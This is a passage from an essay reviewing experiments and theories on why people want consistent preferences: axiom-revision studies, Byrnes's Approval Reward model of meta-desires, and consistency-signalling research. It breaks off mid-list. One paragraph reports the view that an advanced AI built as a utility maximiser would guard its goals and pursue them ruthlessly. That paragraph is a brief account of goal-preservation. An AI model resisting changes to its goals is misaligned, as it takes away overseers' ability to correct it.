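| Consistency | Choose the same way whenever the same two lotteries come up | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep your choice when a lottery you rejected is no longer on offer | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66 | 5 | 17 |
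| Branch independence | Keep your choice when one part that both lotteries share gives way to another | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | Keep your choice when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | Choose the lottery that gives the better chance of exceeding any amount | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six | | 47 | 13 | 37 |

When people settled a conflict, they were much more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck took this as evidence that violations are often mistakes by the chooser's own standards, though they warned against generalising. Other researchers have been less cautious. Bayle and colleagues found that, of 86 papers citing the experiment, 64% use it to support the view that violations are mistakes or that people are willing to correct them.

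### Replications and a contrary result

Bayle and colleagues obtained the original data and reproduced the published figures. They also reanalysed the data, giving subjects with many violations no more weight than others and looking at each rule separately. People who violated a sensible rule were more likely to change their choices to fit it than people who violated its opposite, but this difference was statistically clear for only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. There was little data for some of the other rules. For example, there were only seven violations of the opposite of consistency, because so few people had accepted that rule. It is therefore unclear whether people also regard violations of the other rules as mistakes.

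The same team then ran an online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People again preferred the rule to its opposite, broke it about as often whether or not they had accepted it, and were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. The effects were smaller than in the original experiment.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look good by contrast, and that the original display gave people no reason to want to break a rule. So they dropped the absurd rules and called the rest "choice assistants". They also showed what each lottery would pay in the same circumstances, so that subjects could see what they might regret. Their 237 subjects at the University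 of Bonn could revise all their choices about an axiom together, including those that hadn't broken it.

Fewer subjects accepted the axioms this time. 83% accepted dominance and 68% transitivity, but only 54% accepted consistency (which here meant treating two lotteries as equivalent if they had the same probabilities and prizes) and 40% branch independence. Again, subjects who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had declined it (41% of cases against 39%).

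Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. By this standard, about 70% of the clear cases were intentional. They could classify roughly half of the subjects. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose.

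Some of the difference comes from how Herweg and colleagues counted violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues included everyone. In the Bonn data, someone who broke an axiom and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator if they had initially rejected the axiom, and as unclear if they had accepted it. People who change nothing can therefore add to the intentional cases but never to the mistakes. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had initially accepted the axiom, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. Mistakes then clearly outnumbered intentional violations for dominance, and the two were about equal for transitivity and consistency.

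Both ways of counting are legitimate, depending on the question. People who never wanted to follow an axiom are evidence against a universal desire for coherence, so a study of that desire has to include them. But their choices don't show whether people who do want to follow an axiom will correct their choices when they see a violation.

### Three ways to read a revision

Suppose a man accepts the independence axiom, makes the Allais choices, sees the conflict and switches from D to C. He may have corrected a mistake, because he had always wanted to follow the axiom and hadn't noticed that his choices broke it. He may have deferred to the experimenter, who seemed to think the axiom was important. Or he may have formed a new preference, because he had no firm view about C and D and the axiom gave him a way to decide.

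The main control for deference is to show people the opposite of a sensible rule. Someone who merely wants to please the experimenter should accept a rule and its opposite equally readily, and almost nobody did. But people who had accepted an absurd opposite rule sometimes changed their choices to fit it. When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they favoured the rule 79% of the time if it was sensible and 36% of the time if it was the opposite. So people seem to revise their choices partly because they are ready to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

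Nielsen and Rehbeck ran this control online with 500 people for independence, the axiom violated in the Allais paradox. When people had accepted independence and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, the same rate as for people who had accepted and broken the opposite rule and changed their choices to fit that. These revisions give no sign of a special attachment to independence, although online subjects may pay less attention and fewer people accepted the opposite rule.

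Giving people arguments for both sides also helps detect deference. In the German experiment, Savage's argument persuaded 53% of the people who read it, and Allais's persuaded 36%. Equal shares would have suggested that people just did what they were told. The gap suggests that the content of the arguments mattered, although some people may still have deferred.

Another check is to let people reconsider their choices without mentioning any rule. Herweg and colleagues review several studies that did this and report that people's choices tend to fit expected utility better after they reconsider them. Deference to a rule can't explain this, because nobody had stated one. People could have corrected a mistake or formed a new preference when they thought again.

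New preferences are harder to detect. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects said that the choices which had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most", and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. Someone who had found a mistake could say this, but so could someone with no settled preference. Response times don't distinguish the two either, although researchers often treat a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference. People who changed their choices to fit independence first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule, but people who left the conflict unresolved were just as quick, at 27 seconds.

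The online study included a test of how well people resist tempting wrong answers. Low scorers were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while high scorers did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). If revisions mostly corrected mistakes, one might expect high scorers to change their choices more often than low scorers. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this evidence correlational and hard to interpret, but it counts against the idea that people who think harder always decide to follow the axiom.

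Herweg and colleagues let people revise choices that broke no rule, which shows whether revising creates violations as well as removing them. In 16% of cases, the choices fitted neither a mistake nor an intentional violation. These include every case in which someone broke an axiom only after revising, so revising can't have created many new violations. A better way to test whether people had corrected a mistake or formed a new preference would be to give them new problems of the same kind some weeks later. Someone who had corrected a mistake should follow the axiom again without a reminder, while a preference formed for one pair of lotteries might not carry over. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects revised each violation once, in the same session, so their results can't distinguish corrected mistakes from new preferences.

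### How much incoherence remains

People often leave their choices inconsistent with a rule even after they have accepted the rule and seen the conflict. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people brought their choices into line with the rule in just under half of all cases. Some of the others probably left conflicts alone because they were tired, which doesn't mean they found inconsistency acceptable. The share of conflicts left alone rose from 31% at people's first opportunity to revise a choice about a given axiom to 40% at their last. In another version of the experiment, where subjects had to pay a dollar to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule, it rose from 33% to 65%.

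People dropped dominance and independence more often than the other rules, though even with these two they were more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule. Those who dropped dominance probably didn't see how it applied, since it only requires taking the better chance of more money, and it would be odd to object to that. When Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people their lotteries in a plain list, which made the better one easy to spot, nobody violated dominance. Bayle and colleagues likewise suspect that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

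Branch independence is harder to explain this way. It is the rule the Allais choices break most directly, because C and D are A and B with a shared 89% chance of a million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that nobody dropped it, but they had only one question about it and only 22 violations. In Bonn it was the least popular axiom, and 91% of the clear violations were intentional. Even among people who had accepted it at first, intentional violations outnumbered mistakes, though not by enough to rule out chance.

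The evidence that people want a stable ranking of their options is therefore better than the evidence that they want to maximise expected utility. Even the evidence that they want transitive choices is mixed, since most of the clear violations in Bonn were intentional. These experiments also tested one axiom at a time, mostly for small sums of money. A student who wants her choices between lotteries to be transitive might not want a single ranking that also covers her friends, her work and her sleep.

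## Why would a drive for status make meta-desires simpler?

Byrnes, who works on AI safety and studies how the brain produces motivation, made his proposal in a comment on Millidge's essay. Millidge's remark that people want to be more coherent led him to ask why meta-desires are simpler and more coherent than object-level desires. He answered that object-level desires come from hundreds of things, such as hunger, sex drive and laziness, while a disproportionate share of meta-desires come from one, the drive for social status.

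Byrnes owed the emphasis on status to the economist Robin Hanson, and joked in the comment that he had been reading Hanson. With Kevin Simler, Hanson wrote *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), about hidden motives in everyday life. Byrnes doesn't fully agree with them. He says evolutionary psychologists tend to posit a special instinct for self-deception, which he finds implausible as neuroscience.

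The comment's passage on meta-desires is only a few sentences long and gives no evidence. Byrnes also treats "simple" and "coherent" as nearly the same thing, and so doesn't explain why a single source would produce tidy meta-desires.

### Meaning to learn Swahili

Byrnes quoted the blogger Scott Alexander to explain why people don't do what they say they want to do. When Alexander was younger, hearing someone speak Swahili could make him plan to learn it. He would imagine his friends refusing to believe he was fluent, then being awed when a Kenyan walked by and chatted with him. This daydream made it pleasant to intend to learn Swahili. Studying would have meant long nights with a grammar book, and no single hour would have brought that scene noticeably closer. The natural result, he wrote, is that "I intend to study Swahili, but don't."

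Alexander based this on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's view that thinking is a kind of behaviour, which reward and punishment can shape like any other. People return to thoughts that feel good. But the thought of studying and the act of studying bring separate rewards, and the brain doesn't automatically connect the two. A person has to learn the connection by intending to study, failing, and feeling stupid. After enough failures he may become wary of such plans, and the idea of learning Mongolian will no longer appeal to him.

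This explains the gap between wishes and actions, but not why the wishes are coherent. Someone could enjoy daydreaming about fluent Swahili, a concert career and a quiet life in a cabin, even though they don't fit together. Byrnes adds an explanation of where the pleasure comes from. In Alexander's daydream it comes from his friends' admiration, and Byrnes thinks the same is true of most meta-desires. Alexander's own argument doesn't depend on admiration, since he compares his daydream to the pleasant thought of having an extra bedroom for Grandma, which needn't involve any.

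Strictly speaking, wanting to speak Swahili is also an object-level desire. Alexander would have had a meta-desire if he had wished he enjoyed grammar.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes developed the idea in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system, which learns to repeat whatever has brought it reward. Its reward function determines what counts as a reward. Pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and there are dozens of other entries. In 2023 he spoke of hundreds of things, but a few dozen drives could produce hundreds of desires. He calls one of the entries Approval Reward.

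In the basic case, a man and a woman named Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. He feels good when she seems to feel good and bad when she seems to feel bad, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. The reaction spreads to similar situations, including ones where he only imagines what Zoe would think, so he can reward himself at any time by picturing how he would look to her. Byrnes believes that most people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that the resulting feeling is what people call pride.

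Byrnes's version replaces status with approval, and treats status-seeking as one effect of Approval Reward, along with seeking credit, avoiding blame and following norms. *Social status part 2/2* treats the wish to be liked or admired and the wish to be feared as separate innate drives, so if "status" covers both, meta-desires have two main sources, which can conflict. A manager who wants her staff to like her might wish she were more patient, and if she also wants them to fear her, she might wish she were colder. Byrnes avoids having two sources by speaking only of approval, but then he needs another explanation for people who wish they were more ruthless and don't care whether anyone admires them for it.

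Byrnes also has to explain why approval should affect meta-desires more than other desires. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* (2024), he distinguishes the thought of a thing, X, from the thought of oneself doing or having it, S(X). Either thought can be attractive or repellent. A smoker who is trying to quit is attracted by the thought of a cigarette and repelled by the thought of herself smoking one. A man facing an ice-cold shower may hate the thought of the water but like the thought of being someone who steps in. Byrnes says that people treat a desire for X as their own, or "ego-syntonic", when S(X) feels good. When S(X) feels bad, the desire is "ego-dystonic", and they describe it as an urge that comes over them.

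On this view, thinking about oneself partly means thinking about how one looks to others, so self-reflective thoughts tend to feel good when they show something other people admire. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire the outdoors and laugh at bookishness, he will say that he skipped his walk because he is addicted to a silly book. If they admire learning, he will say that restlessness kept him from his reading. He has the same two object-level desires in both cases, but his friends' tastes determine which one he wants to have.

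The brain mechanism is a hypothesis. Byrnes locates it in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has identified them. As he explains in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, brain scans don't pick up activity on this scale in people, most of the data come from rodents, and science has no complete list of innate human drives. His case rests mainly on how well the idea fits everyday experience, which other theories might fit too. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues against the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing social rules, and offers a cultural explanation. Her criticism doesn't apply directly to Approval Reward, which is a reaction to other people's feelings rather than a mechanism for processing rules, but it does raise the possibility that people learn to care about approval.

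Byrnes could accept this and still say that approval shapes most meta-desires, but it would be harder for him to call approval a single source. If a child learns to want approval because it brings food, safety and company, her meta-desires ultimately come from her desires for all three.

### How wanting something can itself seem good

Byrnes asks what effects a desire can have that would make it seem good or bad to have. He lists three:

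1. The person may act on the desire and get what she wants, along with whatever comes with it.
2. Someone else may be able to read her mind, and treat her better or worse because of what she wants.
3. Her own reward function may respond to her thoughts, so that she gets a reward simply for having the desire, or a punishment.

Approval Reward works in the third way. The man's friends can't see that he would rather read than walk, but he knows it, and his brain rewards him according to what he imagines they would think of it. Byrnes adds that the second way plays a small part, because most people are bad at hiding what they want.

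In a standard utility maximiser, only the first way operates. Suppose an agent gets X with probability q if it wants X and with a lower probability p if it doesn't. In symbols that Byrnes doesn't use, the value to the agent of wanting X is

(q − p) · [u(X) − u(not X)].

This is positive whenever the agent prefers X, so its meta-desires only match its object-level desires. The agent also has a reason to keep the desires it has. If it wants to cure cancer, it wants to keep wanting this until it finds the cure, because otherwise it might stop too early.

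A person with Approval Reward has a further term, a(X), for how good or bad it feels to be someone who wants X:

(q − p) · [u(X) − u(not X)] + a(X).

Suppose eating sweets is worth 4 more to a woman than not eating them, and wanting them raises her chance of eating them from 25% to 75%. Wanting them is then worth 2 to her (0.5 × 4). If her friends look down on people with a sweet tooth, and their disapproval makes a(X) −3, the total value of wanting sweets is −1, so she would rather not want them, even though she does.

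Byrnes uses this contrast to explain a disagreement about artificial intelligence. Researchers who think of advanced AI as a utility maximiser expect it to guard its goals and pursue them ruthlessly. He argues that this seems strange to most other people because nearly everyone they know has Approval Reward. He expects an AI built on reinforcement learning to lack it unless its programmers deliberately add it. Today's language models show some of the behaviour associated with Approval Reward, and he attributes this to their learning by imitating people.

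The contrast also supports his explanation of meta-desires, up to a point. If people's meta-desires only matched their object-level desires, they would be just as untidy. But meta-desires can also differ from object-level ones for reasons other than approval. A smoker who doesn't care what anyone thinks may still want to lose her craving because it makes her smoke and smoking makes her cough. An ideal maximiser would already have weighed the cough against the pleasure and adjusted its desire for cigarettes, but her craving can persist even when she sees that it is bad for her. Uziel and colleagues found that people want more self-control when they are worried about their current goals, and this explanation fits that finding at least as well as approval does.

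Byrnes says that meta-preferences come "mostly (though not exclusively)" from Approval Reward. He accepts that people also want to have some desires because of what those desires lead to, and that a self-reflective thought can feel good for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. One of his examples is a tired person who says, "Screw being 'my best self'", and goes to bed. This person endorses the desire to sleep, although it doesn't fit how they would like others to see them. Nobody has measured what share of meta-preferences comes from Approval Reward. If it were only the largest of five or six sources, it would explain much less of why they look simpler than other desires.

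### Approval for making plans

Millidge's remark was about planning, and Byrnes has an account of how approval supports it. He considers an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in fifteen years and signs up for a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so the rewards of the job can't have trained her to take the class. Something has to make the first step attractive now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always approval. Similarly, someone saving for a car he will buy in three months probably feels proud as soon as he puts the money aside, so the discomfort of saving comes with an immediate reward. He may be telling his friends about his progress, or at least imagining telling them.

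If that is right, people wish they planned more because others admire those who do. Byrnes suggests that a good way to make someone more enterprising is to name that behavior and make clear that others will approve of it.

But the imagined approval that keeps the saver going also kept Alexander daydreaming, since a person can enjoy it without doing the work. One possible difference is that the saver has something to show each month, while an hour of Swahili grammar produces nothing that would impress a friend. Byrnes doesn't say this, but he needs a distinction like this to explain why approval leads to action in one case and only intention in the other.

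Approval also doesn't always favour sticking to a plan. Byrnes points out that Approval Reward gives people no particular reason to preserve their desires. If their friends admire those who grow and change, they will want to change too. He jokes that people call their own changes of mind open-mindedness and other people's flip-flopping. So even if approval is behind most meta-desires, whether it makes people want planning consistency depends on whether the people around them value it.

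### Study, snack and nap

A small example shows what a single source could do for coherence. Suppose a student's drives give three activities the following scores over the day, with higher numbers for stronger desires:

| | Morning | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Snack | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nap | 1 | 2 | 3 |

She has a clear ranking at each time of day. Suppose she tries to work out her overall preferences by counting how often one activity beats another. Study beats snack in the morning and evening, snack beats nap in the morning and at noon, and nap beats study at noon and in the evening. Each wins by two periods to one, so her overall preferences run in a circle.

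Now suppose she asks herself which of these desires she would like to be strongest, and only her parents' opinion matters to her. At any hour, they think best of someone who would rather study than snack, and rather snack than nap. This ranking isn't circular. She still longs for a nap in the evening, but she wishes she longed to study, and she has the same wish at noon and in the morning. Her meta-desires are now simpler than her object-level desires, which is the pattern Byrnes set out to explain.

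Suppose instead that she cares equally about three audiences. Her parents rank the activities as before. Her flatmates, who like long lunches and lazy afternoons, put snack first, then nap, then study. Her running coach, who wants her rested and thinks she eats too much, puts nap first, then study, then snack. These are the same three rankings her drives produced at different hours. If she decides by majority which desires to want, her meta-desires form a circle again, even though approval is still their only source.

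Much of this depends on the majority vote. If she adds up the scores instead, each activity gets 6, so she is indifferent between them, which is coherent but may be unhelpful to her. If she then counts her parents' opinion twice, study gets 9, snack 8 and nap 7, which gives her a clear ranking even though her audiences disagree. So a single source guarantees coherent meta-desires only if the people whose approval she wants agree with one another, or if she always weighs their opinions in the same way.

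The same arithmetic applies to her drives, which is a problem for the status account. In another online discussion, Byrnes described the brain as evaluating a thought by giving each part of it a good or bad mark and adding up the marks. The thought of fetching candy gets a good mark for the candy and a bad mark for having to stand up when tired. If people decide this way, having dozens of drives won't make her preferences circular at any one moment, but it will change her ranking from hour to hour as she gets hungry or tired.

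On Byrnes's own model, then, the advantage of approval is mainly that it is steady, rather than that it is a single source. The student's parents approve of studying as much at noon as they did at nine. This would help explain why people's meta-desires stay the same from hour to hour, and so why people want planning consistency. It does less to explain why they would want coherence in the formal sense.

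Even this steadiness depends on whose approval she has in mind. If she thinks of her flatmates at lunch and her coach at bedtime, her meta-desires will change over the day much as her appetites do. People can reduce such conflicts by choosing whose approval they seek. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, and that people whose friends disapprove of their interests may leave them for friends who share those interests. But few people can choose their parents or their boss. Experiments would have to test whether people care more about consistency when others are watching.

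Audiences also agree more easily in general terms. The student's parents, flatmates and coach might all admire someone who looks after her health, and disagree only about what she should do at two in the afternoon. (This is close to an idea from psychology that Hanson helped to popularise, that people think more abstractly about distant things than about near ones.)

### What people approve of

Even when everyone agrees, what they approve of may be complicated. Byrnes's examples of what wins approval in one group or another include honesty, ruthlessness, rigorous philosophy and skill at skateboarding. A description of everything a person's friends admire could be as long as a description of their culture, covering how to dress, when to joke, how much to earn and how to talk about it. The sentence "I want to be someone my friends admire" is short because it leaves all of this out. Approval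 could therefore make meta-desires simple in the sense of having few sources, without making them short to describe.

Other drives can also shape a person's meta-desires through the people whose approval she wants. If everyone wanted only what others approve of, nothing would determine what that was. A reader raised a related problem with Byrnes, arguing that Approval Reward might keep people punishing those who break norms once the practice exists, but couldn't have started it. Byrnes replied that social patterns begin with conflicts that aren't about approval, as when one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents can pick only one. Approval then builds on the patterns that result. So if the student's parents admire studying because they fear poverty, and her coach admires sleep because he wants to win races, her meta-desires reflect their fears and ambitions, even if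 approval is her only source of motivation.

Millidge raised a different objection. He agreed that people find a rise in status rewarding in itself, even when they are neither hungry nor cold. But he doubted Hanson's view, as he understood it, that this drive directly explains almost all human behaviour. He thought people act on more complex "linguistic" values, or at least that such values come between the drive and what they do. By linguistic values he meant abstract concepts, such as justice, that language helps to shape and communicate.

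Byrnes didn't think words as such were important. People can value one sense of a word but not another, and some struggle to put their values into words at all. But after Millidge explained that he meant concepts more than words, they nearly agreed on this point. Byrnes also agreed that status doesn't explain everything *directly*.

The remaining disagreement affects how tidy meta-desires should be. If approval acts on people through concepts such as honesty, loyalty and ambition, those concepts can clash when people apply them to particular cases. A woman who wants to be both honest and loyal faces a conflict when a friend asks her to lie for him, even if she learned both values by seeking the same people's approval.

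### Values that outlast their source

Byrnes also conceded that he now wants to act with integrity for its own sake, although he thinks that social drives, together with the situations he happened to be in, taught him that doing so is good. He feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he knows that nobody will find out, but it isn't always enough.

This means that the source of a meta-desire can change over a person's life. A girl might first want to love books because her older sister admires readers, and thirty years later want it for its own sake, long after her sister has stopped reading. Approval is then the historical source of her wish but no longer what sustains it. If the same has happened to her wishes to be honest, fit and generous, an adult may have many independent meta-desires that all began with approval. The claim that they come from one source would be true of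 her past, but it wouldn't explain why they fit together now. (Whether having begun this way should count against them is a separate matter.)

Byrnes could answer that such values are less independent than they feel. In his 2025 account, people who are sure that nobody will find out what they did may still feel a little imagined disapproval, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which someone did find out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where the fear doesn't go away immediately even if you know the spider can't get out. A person's integrity might therefore still depend on approval without the person noticing. To find out whether a value does, researchers would have to follow people who left the group that taught it to them and joined one that didn't share it. If the value still depended on approval, it should fade as the new group's opinions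 became more important to them.

### Thinking things through

Byrnes also gives a reason for the simplicity of meta-desires that doesn't require them to share a single source. He starts from the claim that elaborate plans usually involve thinking about oneself. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit considers driving to a friend's house because the smell of smoke there will weaken her resolve. To make this plan, she has to think of herself as someone trying to get around her own commitment, and that thought is so unpleasant that she drops the plan. A quick plan, such as taking a cigarette from her father's bag, can succeed because she carries it out before she thinks about herself.

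Desires that people endorse don't have this problem. A woman who wants to get out of bed can promise herself a caffè mocha at the station, or keep her attention on the thought of standing up. Byrnes suggests that this second method is what people call willpower, and that it often fails because holding attention in place is unpleasant. If she wants to stay in bed, she can find excuses for another five minutes, but they lose their appeal once she notices herself making them.

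In his discussion of how the brain adds up good and bad marks, Byrnes argued that people make their desires more consistent by thinking hard, which tends to bring self-reflective thoughts to mind. He concluded that the things that seem good in those thoughts should end up more consistent than people's other desires.

This would work equally well if self-reflective thoughts felt good for ten reasons and approval was only one of them. A person who wanted to be healthy, useful and well-read, and had spent years working out how to combine the three, might have tidy meta-desires even though they came from several sources. Her thinking would have made them tidy, though approval could still influence which desires she thought about in this way.

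## Does the wish for consistency depend on an audience?

If people want to be consistent mainly because others approve of it, the wish should be stronger when someone is watching and when the people around them admire consistency. A woman whose friends prize spontaneity should care less about consistency than one whose friends prize reliability. Researchers have tested parts of these predictions, but mostly by measuring how consistently people behave. This is only indirect evidence of how consistent they wish to be, since a man may act consistently to impress an employer without wishing to be consistent.

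The status account also requires the desire for status to be strong and widespread. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews the evidence and concludes that the desire is fundamental. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. In the studies it reviews, people's self-esteem, well-being and health appeared to depend on their status, and people of different cultures, ages and personalities all cared about it. Other psychologists disagree. Several well-known lists of basic motives leave status out, and money, power and good looks predict happiness only weakly. Anderson and colleagues reply that these things differ from status. For example, a supervisor who got his job through his family may have power over his staff without having their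 respect.

People's meta-desires needn't come from a strong desire for status. But the definition of status suggests why consistency might earn respect, since others can plan around a consistent person. It also suggests why consistency would earn more respect in some groups than in others. Anderson and colleagues point out that athletic ability brings more status on a sports team than among engineers, and consistency may likewise bring more status among accountants than among jazz musicians.

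### Does consistency pay?

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, built a model in which people act consistently to look strong. A person chooses between red and blue twice, in public. Strong people know which colour they prefer, while weak people rely on a hint before each choice, and the hints can be wrong. Because strong people never switch, anyone who switches looks weak.

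Suppose a weak person's first hint points to red and is the kind of hint that is right 75% of the time. She chooses red. Her second hint points to blue and is the kind that is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she really prefers red is now

(0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.25.

If she cared only about getting the right colour, she would switch to blue. But she also minds if people think she is weak. Let α be the share of strong people in the population, β the harm to her of being taken for weak (where getting the right colour is worth 1), and l the chance that red is right. She sticks with red if

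α·β ≥ 1 − 2l.

The left-hand side is what she gains in reputation by sticking, and the right-hand side is what she expects to lose, here 0.5. If half of all people are strong, she sticks when β is at least 1, meaning that looking weak is at least as bad for her as ending up with the wrong colour. In that case everyone sticks, including people who now think they chose wrongly, so observers learn nothing from seeing someone stick. They would still take a switch as a sign of weakness.

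Nobody in this model values consistency for its own sake. Falk and Zimmermann contrast the model with earlier economic models that assumed a taste for consistency.

The experiment tested the idea with 168 people, mostly students in Bonn. In the main group, 64 people looked at a text of 1,966 letters for up to a minute and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared. They then did the same with a second text, which they knew contained the same number of "e"s. Another 32 people each chose one of two estimators for a further task, and earned more if the one they chose was accurate. These 32 knew only how far apart each estimator's two numbers were. The chosen estimators received €10. A control group of 72 people made the same two estimates, but no one chose between the estimators.

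Three quarters of the choosers picked the estimator whose numbers were closer together, and the estimators seem to have expected this. Each estimator's two numbers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in the control group. In the control group, people with closer estimates also tended to be more accurate, so consistency was a sign of skill. In the main group this connection disappeared, presumably because poor estimators were repeating their first number. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, the version published in Management Science in 2017, includes the same model and experiment.

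This is good evidence that people value consistency in others and act consistently when it earns them money. It is weaker evidence that they want approval, because the estimators could have wanted the €10 without caring about anyone's opinion. The control group may matter more for the status account, because its members knew that the two texts had the same answer and still gave numbers that were 54 apart on average. Some of them may have been honestly reporting what they saw the second time, but there is little sign of a strong private wish to be consistent.

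In a second experiment, 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl. About half wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, while the others only looked. Everyone then learned that another group's average had been 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth (the bowl held 3,000). People who had already given a number made final estimates further from 2,615 than those who hadn't, and they earned less. So people will give up some money to stand by what they said. But Falk and Zimmermann didn't include a group who wrote down a number that nobody would see, so the people who stood by their number may have been defending it to themselves.

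How harshly people judge a change of mind depends on why they think it happened. Falk and Zimmermann cite older studies, including one by Allgeier and colleagues from 1979, in which people associated inconsistency with undesirable traits. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, a switch looks bad because strong people know from the start what they want. If strong people were instead the ones who noticed good evidence, switching could look better than sticking with a first choice. Patients may well admire a doctor who changes the treatment after a blood test. The status account therefore predicts that people want to be consistent only where others would hold a change against them.

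The usual score on the Preference for Consistency scale doesn't show how much someone cares about appearing consistent, because it combines items about appearing consistent with items about being consistent and about wanting one's friends to be predictable. A high scorer may care mainly about her image or hardly care about it at all.

### When someone is watching

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when two of their thoughts are inconsistent or when they act against what they believe. This discomfort leads them to remove the inconsistency, often by changing the belief.

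Festinger's theory doesn't require an audience, but in 1971 the psychologists James Tedeschi, Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma argued that the experimenter served as one in many experiments on dissonance. A student who argues for higher tuition fees and then says he hates the idea looks like a hypocrite or a pushover. He can avoid this by reporting a milder opinion, whatever he thinks privately. This explanation, which psychologists call impression management, requires only that he wants to appear consistent.

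Kitayama, Snibbe and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Is There Any “Free” Choice?* by varying whether people felt watched. They used a standard procedure in which people rate several items, choose between two that they like about equally, and then rate the items again. People often like the chosen item more afterwards and the rejected one less, as if to justify their choice. In four experiments, Japanese participants showed this shift only when something had brought other people to mind, either a questionnaire (in three experiments) or schematic faces that they happened to see (in the fourth). European Americans showed it with or without such reminders.

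The Japanese results fit the status account well. A drawing of a face can't approve of anyone, so any effect it had must have come from the participants' own thoughts about other people. The hypothesised Approval Reward would work this way, because it responds to imagined approval as well as real approval.

The American results fit the status account less well. In 2010, Toshie Imada and Kitayama reported that European Americans justified their choices less when face-like pictures seemed to be watching them, apparently because a choice made under observation felt less free. Kitayama and colleagues suggest that people justify their choices to remove doubts about whatever their culture values in a person, which is competence in North America and the good opinion of others in Japan. Someone who favours the status account could say that Americans want to be competent because other Americans admire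 it, but then being watched should make them justify their choices more.

The status account can explain this too, since a choice made under pressure reveals little about the chooser. But if an audience can either strengthen or weaken the effect, the account predicts very little about audiences unless someone specifies beforehand which will happen.

### Being one's own audience

People also keep rules when nobody is watching. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explained this in 2004 with a model of self-signalling, in which a person's actions are evidence to herself about what she is like. They assumed that people can't recall exactly how strong their past temptations and resolutions were, but do remember what they did. A man who has sworn off cigarettes and smokes one tonight will conclude tomorrow that his will is weak. He will then expect to fail again and see little point in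 trying. The lapse therefore does him more harm than the cigarette alone, and foreseeing that extra harm may be enough to make him keep his rule.

Falk and Zimmermann point out that their model allows the same interpretation. The observer becomes the person's later self, who has forgotten the hints but remembers whether she switched. The share of strong people, α, becomes her confidence that she is strong, and β becomes how much she would mind finding out that she isn't. With the numbers above, she would stick with red even when she is alone, for the same reason she would in front of a crowd.

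This makes private consistency compatible with the status account, if people want to think well of themselves because they want others to think well of them. Byrnes thinks this is mostly why they do, by way of imagined approval. But Bénabou and Tirole argue that confidence in one's own willpower is also useful, because someone who trusts himself to finish a task is more willing to start it. A hermit who had never cared what anyone thought of him would still have this reason to keep his rules.

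Imagined audiences also make the status account harder to refute. If people are more consistent when others are watching, a defender can attribute this to the audience, and if they are just as consistent alone, he can attribute it to an imagined one. Falk and Zimmermann similarly allow that people in their control group may have had some concern for reputation, because they may have been signalling to themselves. This doesn't undermine their test, since they predicted only that the main group would be more consistent than the control group. But the status account is that approval is the *main* source of the wish, so to test it, one has to know roughly how much of the wish would remain without any approval, real or imagined.

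### Consistency without a reputation to protect

In several experiments, people and animals seem to remove inconsistency even when they have no reputation at stake. In 1996, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues had students taste an unpleasant drink, write down in private that they liked it, and throw the paper away. Students who had been free to choose what they wrote rated the drink more favourably afterwards than students who had been told what to write. The students had no public image to protect, though they could have been protecting their self-image.

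Animals are a better test, because monkeys are unlikely to worry about looking inconsistent to others. In 2007, Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom offered stickers to four-year-old children and coloured sweets to capuchin monkeys. They first found three items that a child or monkey seemed to like equally, and offered a choice between two of them. They then offered a choice between the rejected item and the third. Both children and monkeys tended to take the third, as if rejecting an item had made them like it less.

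The economist Keith Chen showed that this could happen without any change in preference. Suppose a monkey has slight preferences among the colours, too slight for the experimenters to detect, and takes red over blue. Three rankings are still possible (from best to worst):

- red, blue, green;
- red, green, blue;
- green, red, blue.

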